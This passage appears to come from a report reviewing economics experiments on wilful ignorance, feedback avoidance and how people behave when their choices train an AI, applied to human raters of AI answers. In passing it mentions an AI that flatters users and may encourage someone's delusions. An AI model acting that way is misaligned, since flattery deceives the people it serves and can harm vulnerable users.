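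In Study 5, Exley and Kessler added a control designed to give an estimate that would be wrong in the opposite direction. The decision maker received both payments, so no one else was affected and image concerns again could not cause avoidance. With more of her own money at stake, she should pay more attention than in the classic game, so this comparison should overstate image concerns. Avoidance was 55%, against 56% in the strangers-only control. Image concerns therefore account for an estimated 15% of avoidance using the new control and 14% using the strangers-only control, which suggests that differences in attention hardly matter. However, the estimates are imprecise. The 9-point difference in Study 5 has a standard error of 5 points, so it is compatible with anything from no effect to about twice the estimate.

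Surprisingly, more than half of the people who received both payments did not look, although it took only one click. They gave up an expected 15 cents in a study with a completion fee of 50 cents. Without looking, the best they could do was choose A, which paid 70 cents in one state and $1.10 in the other, an average of 90 cents. By looking, they could get $1.00 or $1.10, an average of $1.05. Their choice could not be unfair to anyone else, and they had all answered questions showing that they understood the instructions.

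Another objection is that each control changes more than image concerns. In one, participants choose between two strangers instead of between themselves and a stranger. In the other, they receive both payments, so no other person is involved. Exley and Kessler accept that no control is perfect, since removing image concerns requires changing something about the decision. They respond that the two controls have different weaknesses but give nearly the same estimate.

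The strangers-only control could also bias the estimate in the other direction, making the share of avoidance due to image concerns look larger than it is. A person who likes to think of herself as caring might click in the control because she can look good without giving anything up, which would lower avoidance there. Exley and Kessler acknowledge that image concerns can lead people to seek information in this condition, but they do not estimate how often.

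### What else keeps people from looking

Even with no money of her own at stake, a participant might avoid information because she doesn't want to choose between two strangers or learn that she is in the worse state. Exley and Kessler removed both reasons by making options A and B pay the first person the same 50 cents. The options then differed only in how much they paid the second person, and the best possible outcome was the same in both states. In Studies 2 and 3 combined, avoidance among people deciding for strangers fell from 54% to 44%, so dislike of trade-offs and of bad news explains about 10 percentage points of the avoidance. The drop was clear in Study 2 but not statistically significant in Study 3.

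The same change is also relevant to the objection about attention. When the first person's fixed 50 cents went to the decision maker instead of a stranger, avoidance was almost identical, at 44% against 43% in Study 2 and 47% against 45% in Study 3. Once there was no temptation, people did not look more often when they received the money themselves.

Most of the avoidance that remained seems to depend on the screen's layout. In the standard version, participants can choose A or B without ever deciding whether to look. In an active-choice version, Exley and Kessler asked participants whether they wanted to reveal the state before letting them choose between A and B. In Study 5, which used the classic payments, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%.

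This change could work in several ways. It makes the button's purpose clearer to confused participants, gives those who click at random a one-in-two chance of looking instead of one in three, and stops lazy participants from skipping a screen by not looking. It might also undermine an excuse, because people who have clicked "no" find it harder to tell themselves that they never thought about it. Grossman and Hua favour this last explanation for similar results in Grossman's earlier experiments. But in Study 3, where neither option tempted anyone, active choice still reduced avoidance from 45% to 20% among people deciding for strangers. These people had no use for an excuse, so much of the effect must come from making the decision simpler or harder to skip.

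Getting more people to look did not greatly change what they chose. In the conflict state of Study 5, 46% took the selfish option in the standard version, 40% did so with active choice, and 39% did so when told the state at the start. With about 100 people in each group, the 6-point difference between the standard and active-choice versions could easily be due to chance. But people in Study 5 were only 7 points more likely to choose selfishly when they could avoid the information, compared with 20 to 28 points in the four other studies that measured this. Those larger gaps leave more room for active choice to help.

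The effect of the layout is also less dependable than these results suggest. Grossman and Hua cite a paper-and-pen experiment in which many people stayed ignorant even though they had to actively choose to. Putting the decision to look on a separate screen greatly reduced avoidance in one of Grossman and Hua's recent experiments but made almost no difference in an earlier one by Grossman. Grossman and Hua also found in pilot studies that small changes in wording could have large effects.

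### Whether people follow each other

A rater might feel better about not opening her accuracy reports if she hears that most of her colleagues never open theirs. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested this idea with 1,020 US participants from the research platform Prolific. Participants first guessed how many people in an earlier study had looked. Hua then randomly told some of them that 10%, 30% or 70% of earlier participants had stayed ignorant, and told the others nothing. The figures were real and came from different studies.

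People who heard the 70% figure were 8 percentage points more likely to avoid the information than those who heard 30%, and 12 points more likely than those who heard 10%. Sonderegger and colleagues found a similar difference of 9 points in the experiment with the screams, where one person's ignorance made the outcome worse for the whole group. In Hua's experiment, other people's ignorance did not harm the participant, so raters could copy each other's avoidance even when the harm falls entirely on strangers. A model based only on dread would not predict this.

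Participants' expectations about others mattered more than the message they heard. Among participants who heard no figure, 63% of those who had guessed that at least half of people stay ignorant did so themselves, compared with 22% of the others. This is a correlation, and people may assume that others will do what they themselves plan to do. The 217 participants who expected widespread ignorance were about 20 percentage points less likely to avoid the information when they heard that only 10% of people avoid it than similar participants in the other groups. Most participants had expected others to look, and hearing that ignorance was common did not make them significantly more likely to avoid the information.

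Hua also tested whether people convince themselves that avoiding the information is the norm when that belief is convenient. Half of the participants knew from the start that they would make the decision themselves, which gave them a motive to believe that everyone avoids the information. Their guesses about how many people avoid it were no different from those of participants who did not yet know. Participants who heard the 70% figure later rated ignorance as more acceptable to other people, but their own view of whether it was right did not change.

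Avoidance was unusually low throughout. Only 32% of those who heard no figure stayed ignorant, compared with more than 60% in similar studies on Prolific. Hua suggests that asking people to predict what others do may have made them think about what they ought to do. The experiment also removed anyone who failed the comprehension checks three times and let everyone practise with the screen first, so participants may have been less confused than usual.

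### How similar this is to rating AI answers

Many of the people in these experiments were online workers doing short tasks for small payments, as many raters are. Their choices affected people they would never meet. They could see the information with one click, but could also finish the task without it. A labelling page with a link to further guidance has much the same layout.

Raters differ from participants in the classic game mainly in that they usually gain nothing from the harmful option. Someone who compares two answers to a medical question earns the same whichever she picks, which puts her closer to participants in Exley and Kessler's strangers-only control. If a report showed that one kind of answer misleads patients, she could stop choosing it without losing pay, so ignorance would not give her a useful excuse. About half of the participants in the control still did not look at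 the information. On this evidence, many raters would skip such a report, but few would do so to protect their self-image. Asking them directly whether they want to see it might change many of their minds.

Some feedback providers do have something to gain. The piece-rate rater described earlier earns more if she never feels obliged to slow down. A user who enjoys flattery benefits from an AI that flatters, and might prefer not to know how such an AI affects someone with a delusion. The classic game is a better guide to these people, and suggests that image concerns would lead to some avoidance beyond what inattention already causes. It is still an imperfect guide to the rater, because it separates the effort of looking from the cost of behaving well, while for her both take time out of the same paid hour.

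The decision maker in the game also completely controls what the recipient gets, whereas one rater among thousands has very little control over the outcome. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* reports experiments on climate change mitigation that compared people deciding alone with people voting in groups. In every setting, people chose selfishly less often when they could see the harm from the start. The difference was clearest when they decided alone and in one of the voting treatments. Sharing a decision therefore does not always remove the effect of hiding the harm, but these voting groups were far smaller than the number of people who train a commercial AI.

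Pressing the button in the game reveals exactly which option is better for the other person. A page about how a trained AI behaves would rarely show a rater which of two answers to prefer, so she has less reason to open it. Revised labelling instructions are more like the button, and more valuable in one respect, because reading them once can improve hundreds of later comparisons.

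## Experiments that measure what people pay to avoid feedback

In the games described above, a participant could stay ignorant by doing nothing, so researchers had trouble telling people who did not want to know from people who had not noticed the button. Charging for ignorance makes them easier to tell apart. When feedback appears unless a participant pays to block it, distracted participants will receive it, and only those who would rather not see it have a reason to pay. Researchers have used prices to study messages from a person whom the participant treated fairly or unfairly, and news about the participant's own ability. For both kinds of feedback, only a minority would pay to avoid it, and more people would pay to receive it than to avoid it.

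### How to measure willingness to pay

Asking people what they would pay is unreliable if they don't have to pay it. If they must pay whatever amount they name, they have a reason to name too little. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method that avoids both problems in 1964. A participant bids the most she would pay, which is her willingness to pay (WTP), and a computer then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays the price, which may be well below her bid. Otherwise, she pays nothing and the default applies.

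Suppose that blocking a message is worth 40 cents to her, and that the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents. Her best bid is 40. If she bids 60 instead, this changes the outcome only when the price falls between 40 and 60, and she then pays about 50 cents for something worth 40. If she bids 20, this changes the outcome only when the price falls between 20 and 40, and she then misses a chance to buy something worth 40 for about 30. Either mistake costs her about 10 cents one time in five, or 2 cents on average. More generally, if blocking the message is worth v euros to her and she bids b, her expected gain is

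vb − b²/2,

which is highest when b = v. With v = 0.40, a bid of 40 cents gains her 8 cents on average, and a bid of 20 or 60 cents gains her 6.

Two cents is a weak incentive to get the bid right, and many people get it wrong. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023) tested the method on an object of known value. Each of 150 participants in Potsdam could keep the object and receive a fixed payment for it, or name a price at which to sell it. The best price to name was the payment or one unit more. When the payment was 60 units, only 13% named a best price, and the average asking price was 73. When it was 30 units, only 5% did, and the average was 54. Average asking prices rose with the object's value, but they were too high and differed by only 19 units instead of 30. Other researchers Späth cites found that 17% and 8% of participants named the right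 amount, although a study in Uganda found about 86%.

*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* discusses evidence that bids can also depend on the range of possible prices. Someone might bid less when prices go up to €1 than when they go up to €10. Comparing two groups that face the same range of prices is therefore safer than relying on the exact bids.

Bids of zero are another difficulty, because a person who bids nothing to block a message might be indifferent, might not have read the instructions, or might be eager to see it. To find out how many people want the message, researchers also have to charge some of them for receiving it.

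### Paying to block a message from the person affected

Schmidt, Schwieren and Vollmann (2020), in *The Value of Verbal Feedback in Allocation Decisions*, did both. They paired up 234 people in a laboratory at Heidelberg University. One person in each pair, whom economists call the dictator, divided €10, and the other had no say. Dictators could either split the money evenly or keep €8 and leave €2. Of the 117 dictators, 54 chose the fair split and 63 the unfair one.

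Dictators knew from the start that the recipient might send them a message afterwards. Each had €1 to bid with, and the price was equally likely to be anything from zero to €1. One group of dictators would receive a message only if they paid for it, while the other would receive one unless they paid to block it. The recipient had three minutes to write anything they liked, and the message then stayed on the dictator's screen for three minutes with no way to close it. While some recipients wrote messages, everyone else copied out a neutral text so that the sound of typing wouldn't reveal who was writing.

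| Dictators could pay to | Their split | Bid above zero | Average bid | Average among those who bid above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the message | Fair (5/5) | 15 of 26 (58%) | €0.22 | €0.38 |
| Receive the message | Unfair (8/2) | 15 of 33 (45%) | €0.11 | €0.23 |
| Block the message | Fair (5/5) | 1 of 28 (4%) | €0.00 | €0.10 |
| Block the message | Unfair (8/2) | 8 of 30 (27%) | €0.17 | €0.62 |

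Unfair dictators, who had kept most of the money, were more likely than fair ones to pay to block the recipient's message (p = 0.026), and they bid more (p = 0.013). Confusion about the bidding is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected fair dictators too, and 27 of the 28 fair dictators bid nothing. When dictators could pay to receive a message, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many bid (p = 0.435) or how much they bid (p = 0.232). Many unfair dictators were therefore willing to pay to hear from the recipient.

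Across both kinds of dictator, 51% of those who could pay to receive a message did so, and 16% of those who could pay to block one did. Nobody faced both choices, but if the two groups were alike, about half of all dictators would have paid to receive the message, a sixth would have paid to block it, and a third would have paid for neither.

The few who avoided the message seem to have felt strongly about it. Unfair dictators who paid to block it bid 62 cents on average, while those who paid to receive it bid 23 cents (p = 0.004). The true gap could be larger, since nobody could bid more than €1. Schmidt and colleagues also report a significant difference (p < 0.001) between the shares of unfair dictators who paid to receive the message (15 of 33) and to block it (8 of 30). This appears to be an error, because a difference of that size could be due to chance (p > 0.1).

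At the end, the dictators explained their bids in their own words, and two assistants who did not know the hypotheses sorted the answers. Among unfair dictators in the group that could block the message, 83% mentioned expecting negative feedback and 33% mentioned shame or guilt. Only eight of these dictators paid, so each percentage probably represents a handful of people. Their expectations were mostly right, since 66% of the messages to unfair dictators were negative, though 20% expressed understanding. Of the messages to fair dictators, 85% were positive.

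People paid to receive a message both out of curiosity and to give the recipient a chance to express their feelings. Unfair dictators most often said they wanted to give the recipient that chance (64%), followed by curiosity (55%). Fair dictators mentioned curiosity (63%) more often than letting the recipient speak (36%). A rater who opens a report on an AI gives nobody a chance to speak, so these bids may overstate how much people would pay for information alone.

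This avoidance differs from wilful ignorance in the classic game, where not knowing makes it easier to take the money. Here the dictators had already taken it and knew what it had cost the other person, and the message could not oblige them to give anything up. They also knew what their choice implied about them, so self-signalling does little to explain why they would block the message. The motives they gave fit the theory of motivated attention better, since a reproachful message would make them think more about something unpleasant. They may also have disliked being criticised by another person, even an anonymous one.

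Schmidt and colleagues could not randomly assign people to behave unfairly, so fair and unfair dictators may have differed in other ways. People who keep €8 might be more averse to criticism in general. Or they might be less averse, because someone who dreads criticism could have chosen the fair split to avoid it. Schmidt and colleagues consider the second possibility more likely and argue that it would make their estimate of avoidance too low.

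Chance is a bigger concern, because only 30 unfair dictators could block the message. Eight of them (27%) paid to do so, which is compatible with a true share from about 14% to 44%. If one of the eight had bid nothing, the difference in shares between fair and unfair dictators would no longer have been significant at the 5% level (p = 0.053).

### Paying to avoid news about one's own ability

Experiments on test results are more relevant to a rater's accuracy score than experiments on messages from a stranger. In Eil and Rao's *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), participants received imperfect clues about how they ranked within a group on intelligence and physical attractiveness. They could then pay to learn their exact rank or pay to avoid learning it. Castagnetti and Schmacker note in *Protecting the Ego* (2021) that a considerable proportion would pay to avoid it, as in a similar experiment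 by Möbius and others. People who thought they ranked higher were more eager to find out. Because participants had already seen some clues, those who avoided their exact rank may have had bad news and wanted to keep what doubt remained.

Exam ranks are more useful than a beauty ranking because students can respond by changing how much they study. Castagnetti and Rury (2024), in *Student Demand For Relative Performance Feedback*, surveyed students in six introductory economics classes at a Californian university within a day of their first midterm exam. The students knew their scores but not their ranks. Each made 21 choices about whether to learn their rank, on terms ranging from receiving $10 to paying $10, and one of these choices could determine what they were paid and whether they saw the rank. A student who turned down an offer of $5 to learn her rank was in effect paying $5 to avoid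 it.

About 43% of the students would pay to learn their rank, by an average of $4.30, and 46% would pay nothing either way. The remaining 10% would pay an average of $7.96 to avoid learning it. Castagnetti and Rury think more than 10% dislike the news itself, because some students would accept unpleasant news that was useful. The rank seemed to be useful, since students who found that they had done worse than they thought raised their estimate of the study time they needed by nearly three hours a week.

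The figure could also be too high. A student who chose the "don't learn" option on every line without reading would look like someone willing to give up $10 to avoid learning her rank, and the average of $7.96 suggests that many avoiders were near that limit. However, none of the 29 students who tried the procedure beforehand said it was confusing. The sample was also selective, since only 235 of 1,429 students completed the survey, and they had scored about 7 points higher on the exam than the others.

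Students who expected a poor rank were no more likely than others to avoid learning it. In the experiment by Golman and colleagues on recognising emotions, by contrast, people were less willing to work for their scores when the scores were likely to be poor. Castagnetti and Rury suggest that the effects of low expectations may cancel out in a real course, because a struggling student has more to fear from her rank but also more to gain from knowing it. The same could be true of a rater who suspects that her labels are poor and whose contract depends on improving them.

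### Choosing softer feedback

A person who would not pay to avoid feedback might still prefer it to be vague. Castagnetti and Schmacker tested this at the University of Warwick by letting 216 people choose the source of their feedback. Everyone took an intelligence test. About half got feedback on whether they had scored in the top half of their session, and the others on whether a random number they had received was in the top half of a set of four. Both groups could win money by accurately estimating how likely their score or number was to be in the top half, so everyone had a reason to want the clearest feedback.

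The feedback came from one of two urns, each with ten coloured balls. In the clear version, the urn for the top half held six green balls, two red and two grey, and the urn for the bottom half held two green, six red and two grey. A green ball came with the words "You are in the top half", a red one with "You are in the bottom half", and a grey one with three dots. The soft version was the same except that all the red balls were grey. A participant who drew grey in the soft version had therefore probably received bad news, but she saw only the three dots. If she began with even odds of being in the top half, she should have lowered her estimate to 25% after a red ball in the clear version and to 33% after a grey ball in the soft version.

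When the feedback was about their intelligence, 36.4% of people chose the soft version, compared with 17.0% when it was about a random number. The second figure measures confusion or carelessness, so the difference of 19 percentage points is the better estimate of how many people were protecting their pride. Exley and Kessler used the same reasoning when they compared the classic game with a control.

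Further choices distinguished a preference for vague feedback from a preference for less information. When one source gave the same red and green signals as the clear version but more blanks, the share of people choosing it was 13.5 percentage points higher for intelligence than for a random number. When two sources were equally informative but one made the bad news grey and the other made the good news grey, about 74% of people chose grey bad news about their intelligence. People with a random number split almost evenly. Participants also lowered their estimates too little after grey bad news, but only when it concerned their intelligence.

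Such a preference would be hard to notice among raters. A rater who chose a supervisor known for praising good work and saying nothing about bad work would still receive feedback, so would not be counted as avoiding it.

### Demand among online workers, and gender

In *Gender and preferences for performance feedback*, Coffman and Klinowski (2024) recruited 995 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them five minutes to answer up to 30 questions on subjects such as mathematics and mechanics. The workers could then choose whether to see their score and their rank among ten people. In place of a payment, the study used a dull task of dragging ten sliders to set positions, which took around 45 seconds. Workers who received the feedback had to type it back in, so they could not choose it and then avoid reading it.

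More than two-thirds chose the feedback even when they had to move the sliders to get it. This figure excludes the 14% of workers whose choices contradicted each other, probably because they were confused. Workers who expected a better rank were more likely to move the sliders for feedback. Each place higher they expected to rank, out of ten, was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points, after adjusting for their true rank. To test whether confidence was the cause, Coffman and Klinowski had randomly given some workers a harder test, which made them less confident. These workers were also less likely to move the sliders for feedback, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the question (p = 0.165).

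Women were less confident than men with the same results, but they were about 3 percentage points more likely to pay for feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points less likely to 9 points more likely. A separate group of people had predicted that women would be about 4 points less likely to pay. Coffman and Klinowski also found no greater avoidance among women in a second experiment, in which 1,350 workers could learn how a recruitment professional had ranked their answers to interview questions. In the exam study, women would pay $1 more than men to learn their rank. Möbius and others, however, reported that women were more likely than men to pay to avoid their results. On this evidence, a developer could not use gender to predict which raters will avoid feedback.

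### How far this carries over to raters

Avoidance was much less common in these experiments than in the games with a reveal button, where 40% stayed ignorant on average. This is probably partly because people who skip information passively do not pay to avoid it. The comparison is rough because the information was different, and because a price also deters people who would prefer not to know, but not strongly enough to bid a few cents.

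In both studies that report amounts, fewer people avoided feedback than wanted it, but those who avoided it had stronger preferences. They would give up 62% of the maximum in Heidelberg and 80% in California, whereas those who wanted feedback would pay between 23% and 43%. The amounts, 62 cents and nearly $8, are hard to compare because the maximum was ten times higher in California. They would also be a poor guide to what a rater would pay to avoid opening a report. Researchers could use the same methods to measure that, or to measure what people would pay to get or avoid other information, such as an explanation of an AI's decision.

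The stakes were also low because an unfair dictator in Heidelberg had cost a stranger only €3. A rater might learn that an AI she helped to train had encouraged someone's delusions, which would be far more painful. But she would share responsibility with thousands of others and with the developer, whereas the dictator alone was responsible for the €3. Nobody knows whether the severity of the harm or the shared responsibility matters more.

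The exam study is a closer guide to accuracy reports than the experiments on intelligence or beauty, because a rater can use her score to improve. But an exam has correct answers, whereas a rater can dismiss a poor score as a difference of taste, so she may have less reason to pay either to avoid it or to see it. The recruitment professional's rankings, which were also a matter of judgement, would be a good starting point for an experiment with raters.

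News about people whom the AI has harmed is more like the message in Heidelberg, except that the dictators had known all along what their choice did. Most raters have not knowingly harmed anyone for money, so they may expect as little reproach as the fair dictators, almost none of whom paid to avoid the message. A rater who has been picking the longer answer without reading either one is more like the unfair dictators. If a developer showed such news to everyone by default and charged a small fee to hide it, probably few raters would pay, but those few could include disproportionately many of those who gave the worst labels.

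## Experiments in which people know their choices train an AI

The experiments described so far did not involve training an AI, so they don't show whether people behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. If they do, and the change leaves them worse off, they have a motive to avoid finding out whether their choices train an AI. Two groups of researchers have studied how people behave when they are told about the training. In one group's experiments, participants who knew gave up small sums to reject unfair offers. The other group told all its participants, and those who shared the training with others took more for themselves than those who trained an AI alone.

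### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, which economists introduced in 1982, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though someone who cared only about money should accept any offer above zero. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make responders angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

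Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more offers when an AI is learning from them. Their first experiment had 213 participants from Prolific, who always played as responders. Each saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would encounter in a follow-up session within a few weeks. With every offer, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train the AI. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

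Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting every unfair offer would have cost them only about 5 cents on average. Rejecting unfair offers could also have earned them more in the follow-up session, when the rate rose to 15%. If the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, a participant whose bonus depended on that round would get 45 cents more.

Participants who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers than other participants did (p = 0.01), but not more of the fair ones. Treiman and colleagues plot the rejection rates but do not give the numbers. By a rough calculation from their test statistics, the groups differed by 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

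A second experiment tested whether people rejected unfair offers during training only to get better offers themselves later. It repeated the two conditions, with 127 people training an AI they would meet and 101 not training one, and added 107 people training an AI that only other participants would meet. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the group not training an AI, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. Those who would never meet the AI rejected about as many as those who would, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Both training groups also rejected more offers of $4, which had not happened in the first experiment.

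Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. They also mention a more self-interested possibility, that participants trained a fair AI for others because they expected others to do the same for them. Another variation makes this less likely. The results were similar when the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work. But a fair AI would not have helped any other participant in that case either, so the result also casts doubt on the idea that people were trying to help.

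A simpler explanation is that the reminders made people think about how they ought to behave, or made them feel watched. Only the training groups saw the picture of a webcam, which suggests an observer, so some of the effect could come from concern about social image rather than AI. Researchers could test this by showing the same picture to the group whose choices didn't train the AI, with a note that the researchers were recording their choices.

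### How long the change lasts

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments with the same game. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the university's account of the article, gives roughly 200 to 300 participants per experiment. People again made fairer choices when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it.

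Before a second session, the researchers told participants that their choices would no longer train an AI. The new finding was that those who had trained one in the first session kept rejecting unfair offers. The second session took place two or three days after the first, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024), so the change lasted at least that long. Treiman and colleagues interpret this persistence as a habit.

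A few minutes of play is not much time to form a habit, and there are other explanations. Participants may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or may have settled on a reasonable offer in the first session and seen no reason to reconsider. Using a different game in the second session would help separate these explanations, since participants would have no old answers to repeat. Whatever the cause, a developer who told people about training and later stopped could not assume that they would return to their earlier behaviour.

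### Whether people think it through

The researchers did not ask participants in these experiments why they made their choices. In WashU's account, Kool suggested that participants might not have been thinking about the future at all and could have been "taking the easy way out" by rejecting whatever seemed unfair.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments. Earlier participants had trained an AI that would make offers, but these participants trained one that would respond to offers, which either they or other participants would make in a later session. This reversed the financial incentive. If a participant's AI learned to accept $2, she could later propose to keep $8, but if it learned to reject $2, she would have to offer more. Accepting every offer would therefore earn her the most money in both sessions.

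Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues assume that anyone who deliberated would have accepted the offers and made more money, so they take the rejections as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* gives some independent support for linking rejection with intuition. In that study, 306 people responded to 20 offers, and those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers accepted more of the offers.

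Other evidence suggests the opposite, that rejecting an unfair offer may take some thought. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* describes an experiment in which some participants had to do a second mental task while they played, which should make people rely more on intuition. They became more likely to accept unfair offers from a high-status proposer, but no more or less likely to accept them from a low-status one.

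Treating deliberation as the pursuit of money is also a problem, because a participant could think carefully, decide that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers, and reject them for that reason. Her choices would look the same as those of someone acting on impulse. The experiments do show that participants were not mainly trying to maximise their earnings, which fits the finding that they behaved the same way when nobody would face the AI.

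### When the AI affects future participants

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval studied people who could give someone else an unfair deal, rather than receive one as in the ultimatum game. They ran two online experiments in summer 2020 with students from Goethe University Frankfurt. Participants first earned points in a tedious search task and were then put into pairs. The dictator in each pair made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with the receiver. One option always gave the dictator at least as many points as the other, so the researchers called it the selfish option.

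The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices at random. They then used a random forest, a standard machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict from the dictator's choices what she would do in a 31st round. They paid out that prediction too, so the AI's decision counted for as much as her 30 choices combined. Every dictator knew this before she started.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, varied whether the training also affected later participants. The last column of this table covers only the games in which the selfish option left the receiver worse off.

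| What the dictator's choices affected through the AI | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own pair's pay | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| Her own pair's pay and a future pair's | 34 | 71% | 68% |
| The same, and she later received half of what the AI gave the future dictator | 30 | 73% | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future receiver's amount instead | 31 | 59% | 48% |
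| Her own pair's pay, with a 50% chance that the AI's two payments would be swapped | 32 | 64% | 58% |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect a future pair made no detectable difference. The estimate for conflict games is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points less selfish to 15 points more. The dictators' influence was also only partial, because half of the training data for the future pair's AI would come from that pair's own dictator. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that raters will take more care if told their work affects strangers.

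Dictators chose the selfish option in 48% of conflict games when they might end up with the future receiver's share, compared with 73% when they were sure to get the future dictator's share (p < 0.001). They also took longer over each choice when they were unsure which share they would get, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9.

Some of this is self-interest, since a dictator who might receive the receiver's share has a reason to make it bigger. To find out how much, Klockmann and colleagues estimated the weight w that a typical dictator put on the receiver's payoff, using the formula

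utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × receiver's payoff,

with one value of w for when she was ahead of the receiver and another for when she was behind. The possible swap affected only a small part of her pay. In expectation, the receiver's amounts made up 10% of her total, so a purely selfish dictator would act as if w were 0.1 instead of zero. The estimated weight rose by more than that, from 0.34 to 0.51 when she was ahead and from −0.04 to 0.25 when she was behind.

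Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. They suggest that the chance of becoming the receiver made dictators see the decision more broadly. The effect also seemed stronger when a future pair was involved. Dictators who risked a swap only within their own pair had more money at stake in the receiver's payoff but made more selfish choices (58% against 48% in conflict games, p = 0.039). This second comparison is much weaker, and it was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

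### When many people train the same AI

Commercial developers rarely train an AI on only one person's choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games to examine diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome because others share in causing it.

| Dictator's share of the AI's training data | Whose pay that AI decided | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games |
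|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Her own pair's | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| Half | Her own pair's and one other pair's | 34 | 77% | 80% |
| 1% | Her own pair's | 29 | 79% | 80% |
| All | Only another pair's | 30 | 71% | 69% |

Dictators who supplied 1% of the training data chose the selfish option in conflict games 14 percentage points more often than those who supplied all of it (p = 0.019). When dictators were ahead, the estimated weight they put on the receiver's payoff was 0.39 if they supplied all the data and 0.25 if they supplied 1%. With these weights, a typical dictator who supplied all the data would give up a point if the receiver gained at least 1.5 points, while one who supplied 1% would do so only if the receiver gained about 3.

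These two conditions differ in the dictator's control over her future earnings as well as in her responsibility. A sole trainer knows that her choices determine what she will earn from the AI, whereas a dictator with 1% of the influence has almost no control over that payment and might take more in the first 30 rounds to compensate. Klockmann and colleagues included the condition in the last row to separate the two explanations. In that condition, the dictator alone trained an AI that decided another pair's pay, and somebody else's choices trained the AI that decided hers. She therefore had full responsibility for an AI but could not use it to earn more. If the loss of future earnings made dictators more selfish, those in this condition should have been about as selfish as those with 1% of the influence. Instead, they behaved much like the sole trainers whose own pay was at stake.

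That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 30. Comparing the last row directly with the 1% condition is more informative. Dictators in both had little or no influence over their own later pay, but those who were fully responsible for an AI chose selfishly in conflict games about 12 percentage points less often, a difference of roughly twice its standard error. This comparison also leaves out the 34 sole trainers in the first row, who also make up the first row of the previous table. If they happened to be unusually generous, comparisons with them would exaggerate the effect of sharing responsibility.

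The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between sole trainers and dictators with 1% of the influence runs from about 3 to 26 points. The researchers also collected data from 61 dictators who supplied half of the training data, but they analysed only the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups.

Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If people adjusted their behaviour in proportion to their influence, dictators who supplied half of the data should have changed only about half as much as those who supplied 1%. Perhaps having even one other person to share the blame is enough to change behaviour. If so, a developer would gain little by cutting its pool of raters from 5,000 to 40. However, the dictators who supplied half of the data were also affecting a second pair, and the experiment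 could have missed a real difference of several points between the two groups.

Dictators who expected others to be selfish were more selfish themselves. Klockmann and colleagues asked them to predict what an AI trained by the others would choose in three games. For each additional selfish prediction, the share of selfish choices was 9 points higher. The link was strongest among people who were the only ones training another pair's AI (13.5 points) and was not statistically significant among those with 1% of the influence (5 points). The researchers suggest that people with hardly any influence need no further excuse to be selfish. But the difference between those two estimates could be due to chance, and, as in Hua's experiment, the link is only a correlation.

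The published version of the study, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), reaches the same conclusion about responsibility and also reports that the trained algorithms favoured selfish decisions. Diffusion of responsibility among the people who supply the data can therefore harm the people the AI later affects.

### Why knowing and sharing could have opposite effects

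These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who were not training one. They did not tell participants how many others were training it, so a participant could easily have imagined that the AI would learn from her alone. All the dictators in the Frankfurt experiment knew they were training an AI, and the researchers varied how much of the data came from them. Knowing that they are training an AI could make people fairer when they believe their choices matter, and sharing the training with others could then remove some or all of that effect.

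The games also differ in who benefits from unfairness. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 is refusing unfair treatment of herself and may be angry, while a dictator has to give up an advantage for someone else's sake and has nobody to be angry at. People might be keener to teach an AI not to cheat them than to teach it not to favour them. Responders also risked a few cents, while participants in Frankfurt earned about €14 each, and people are generally less willing to reject unfair offers when more money is involved.

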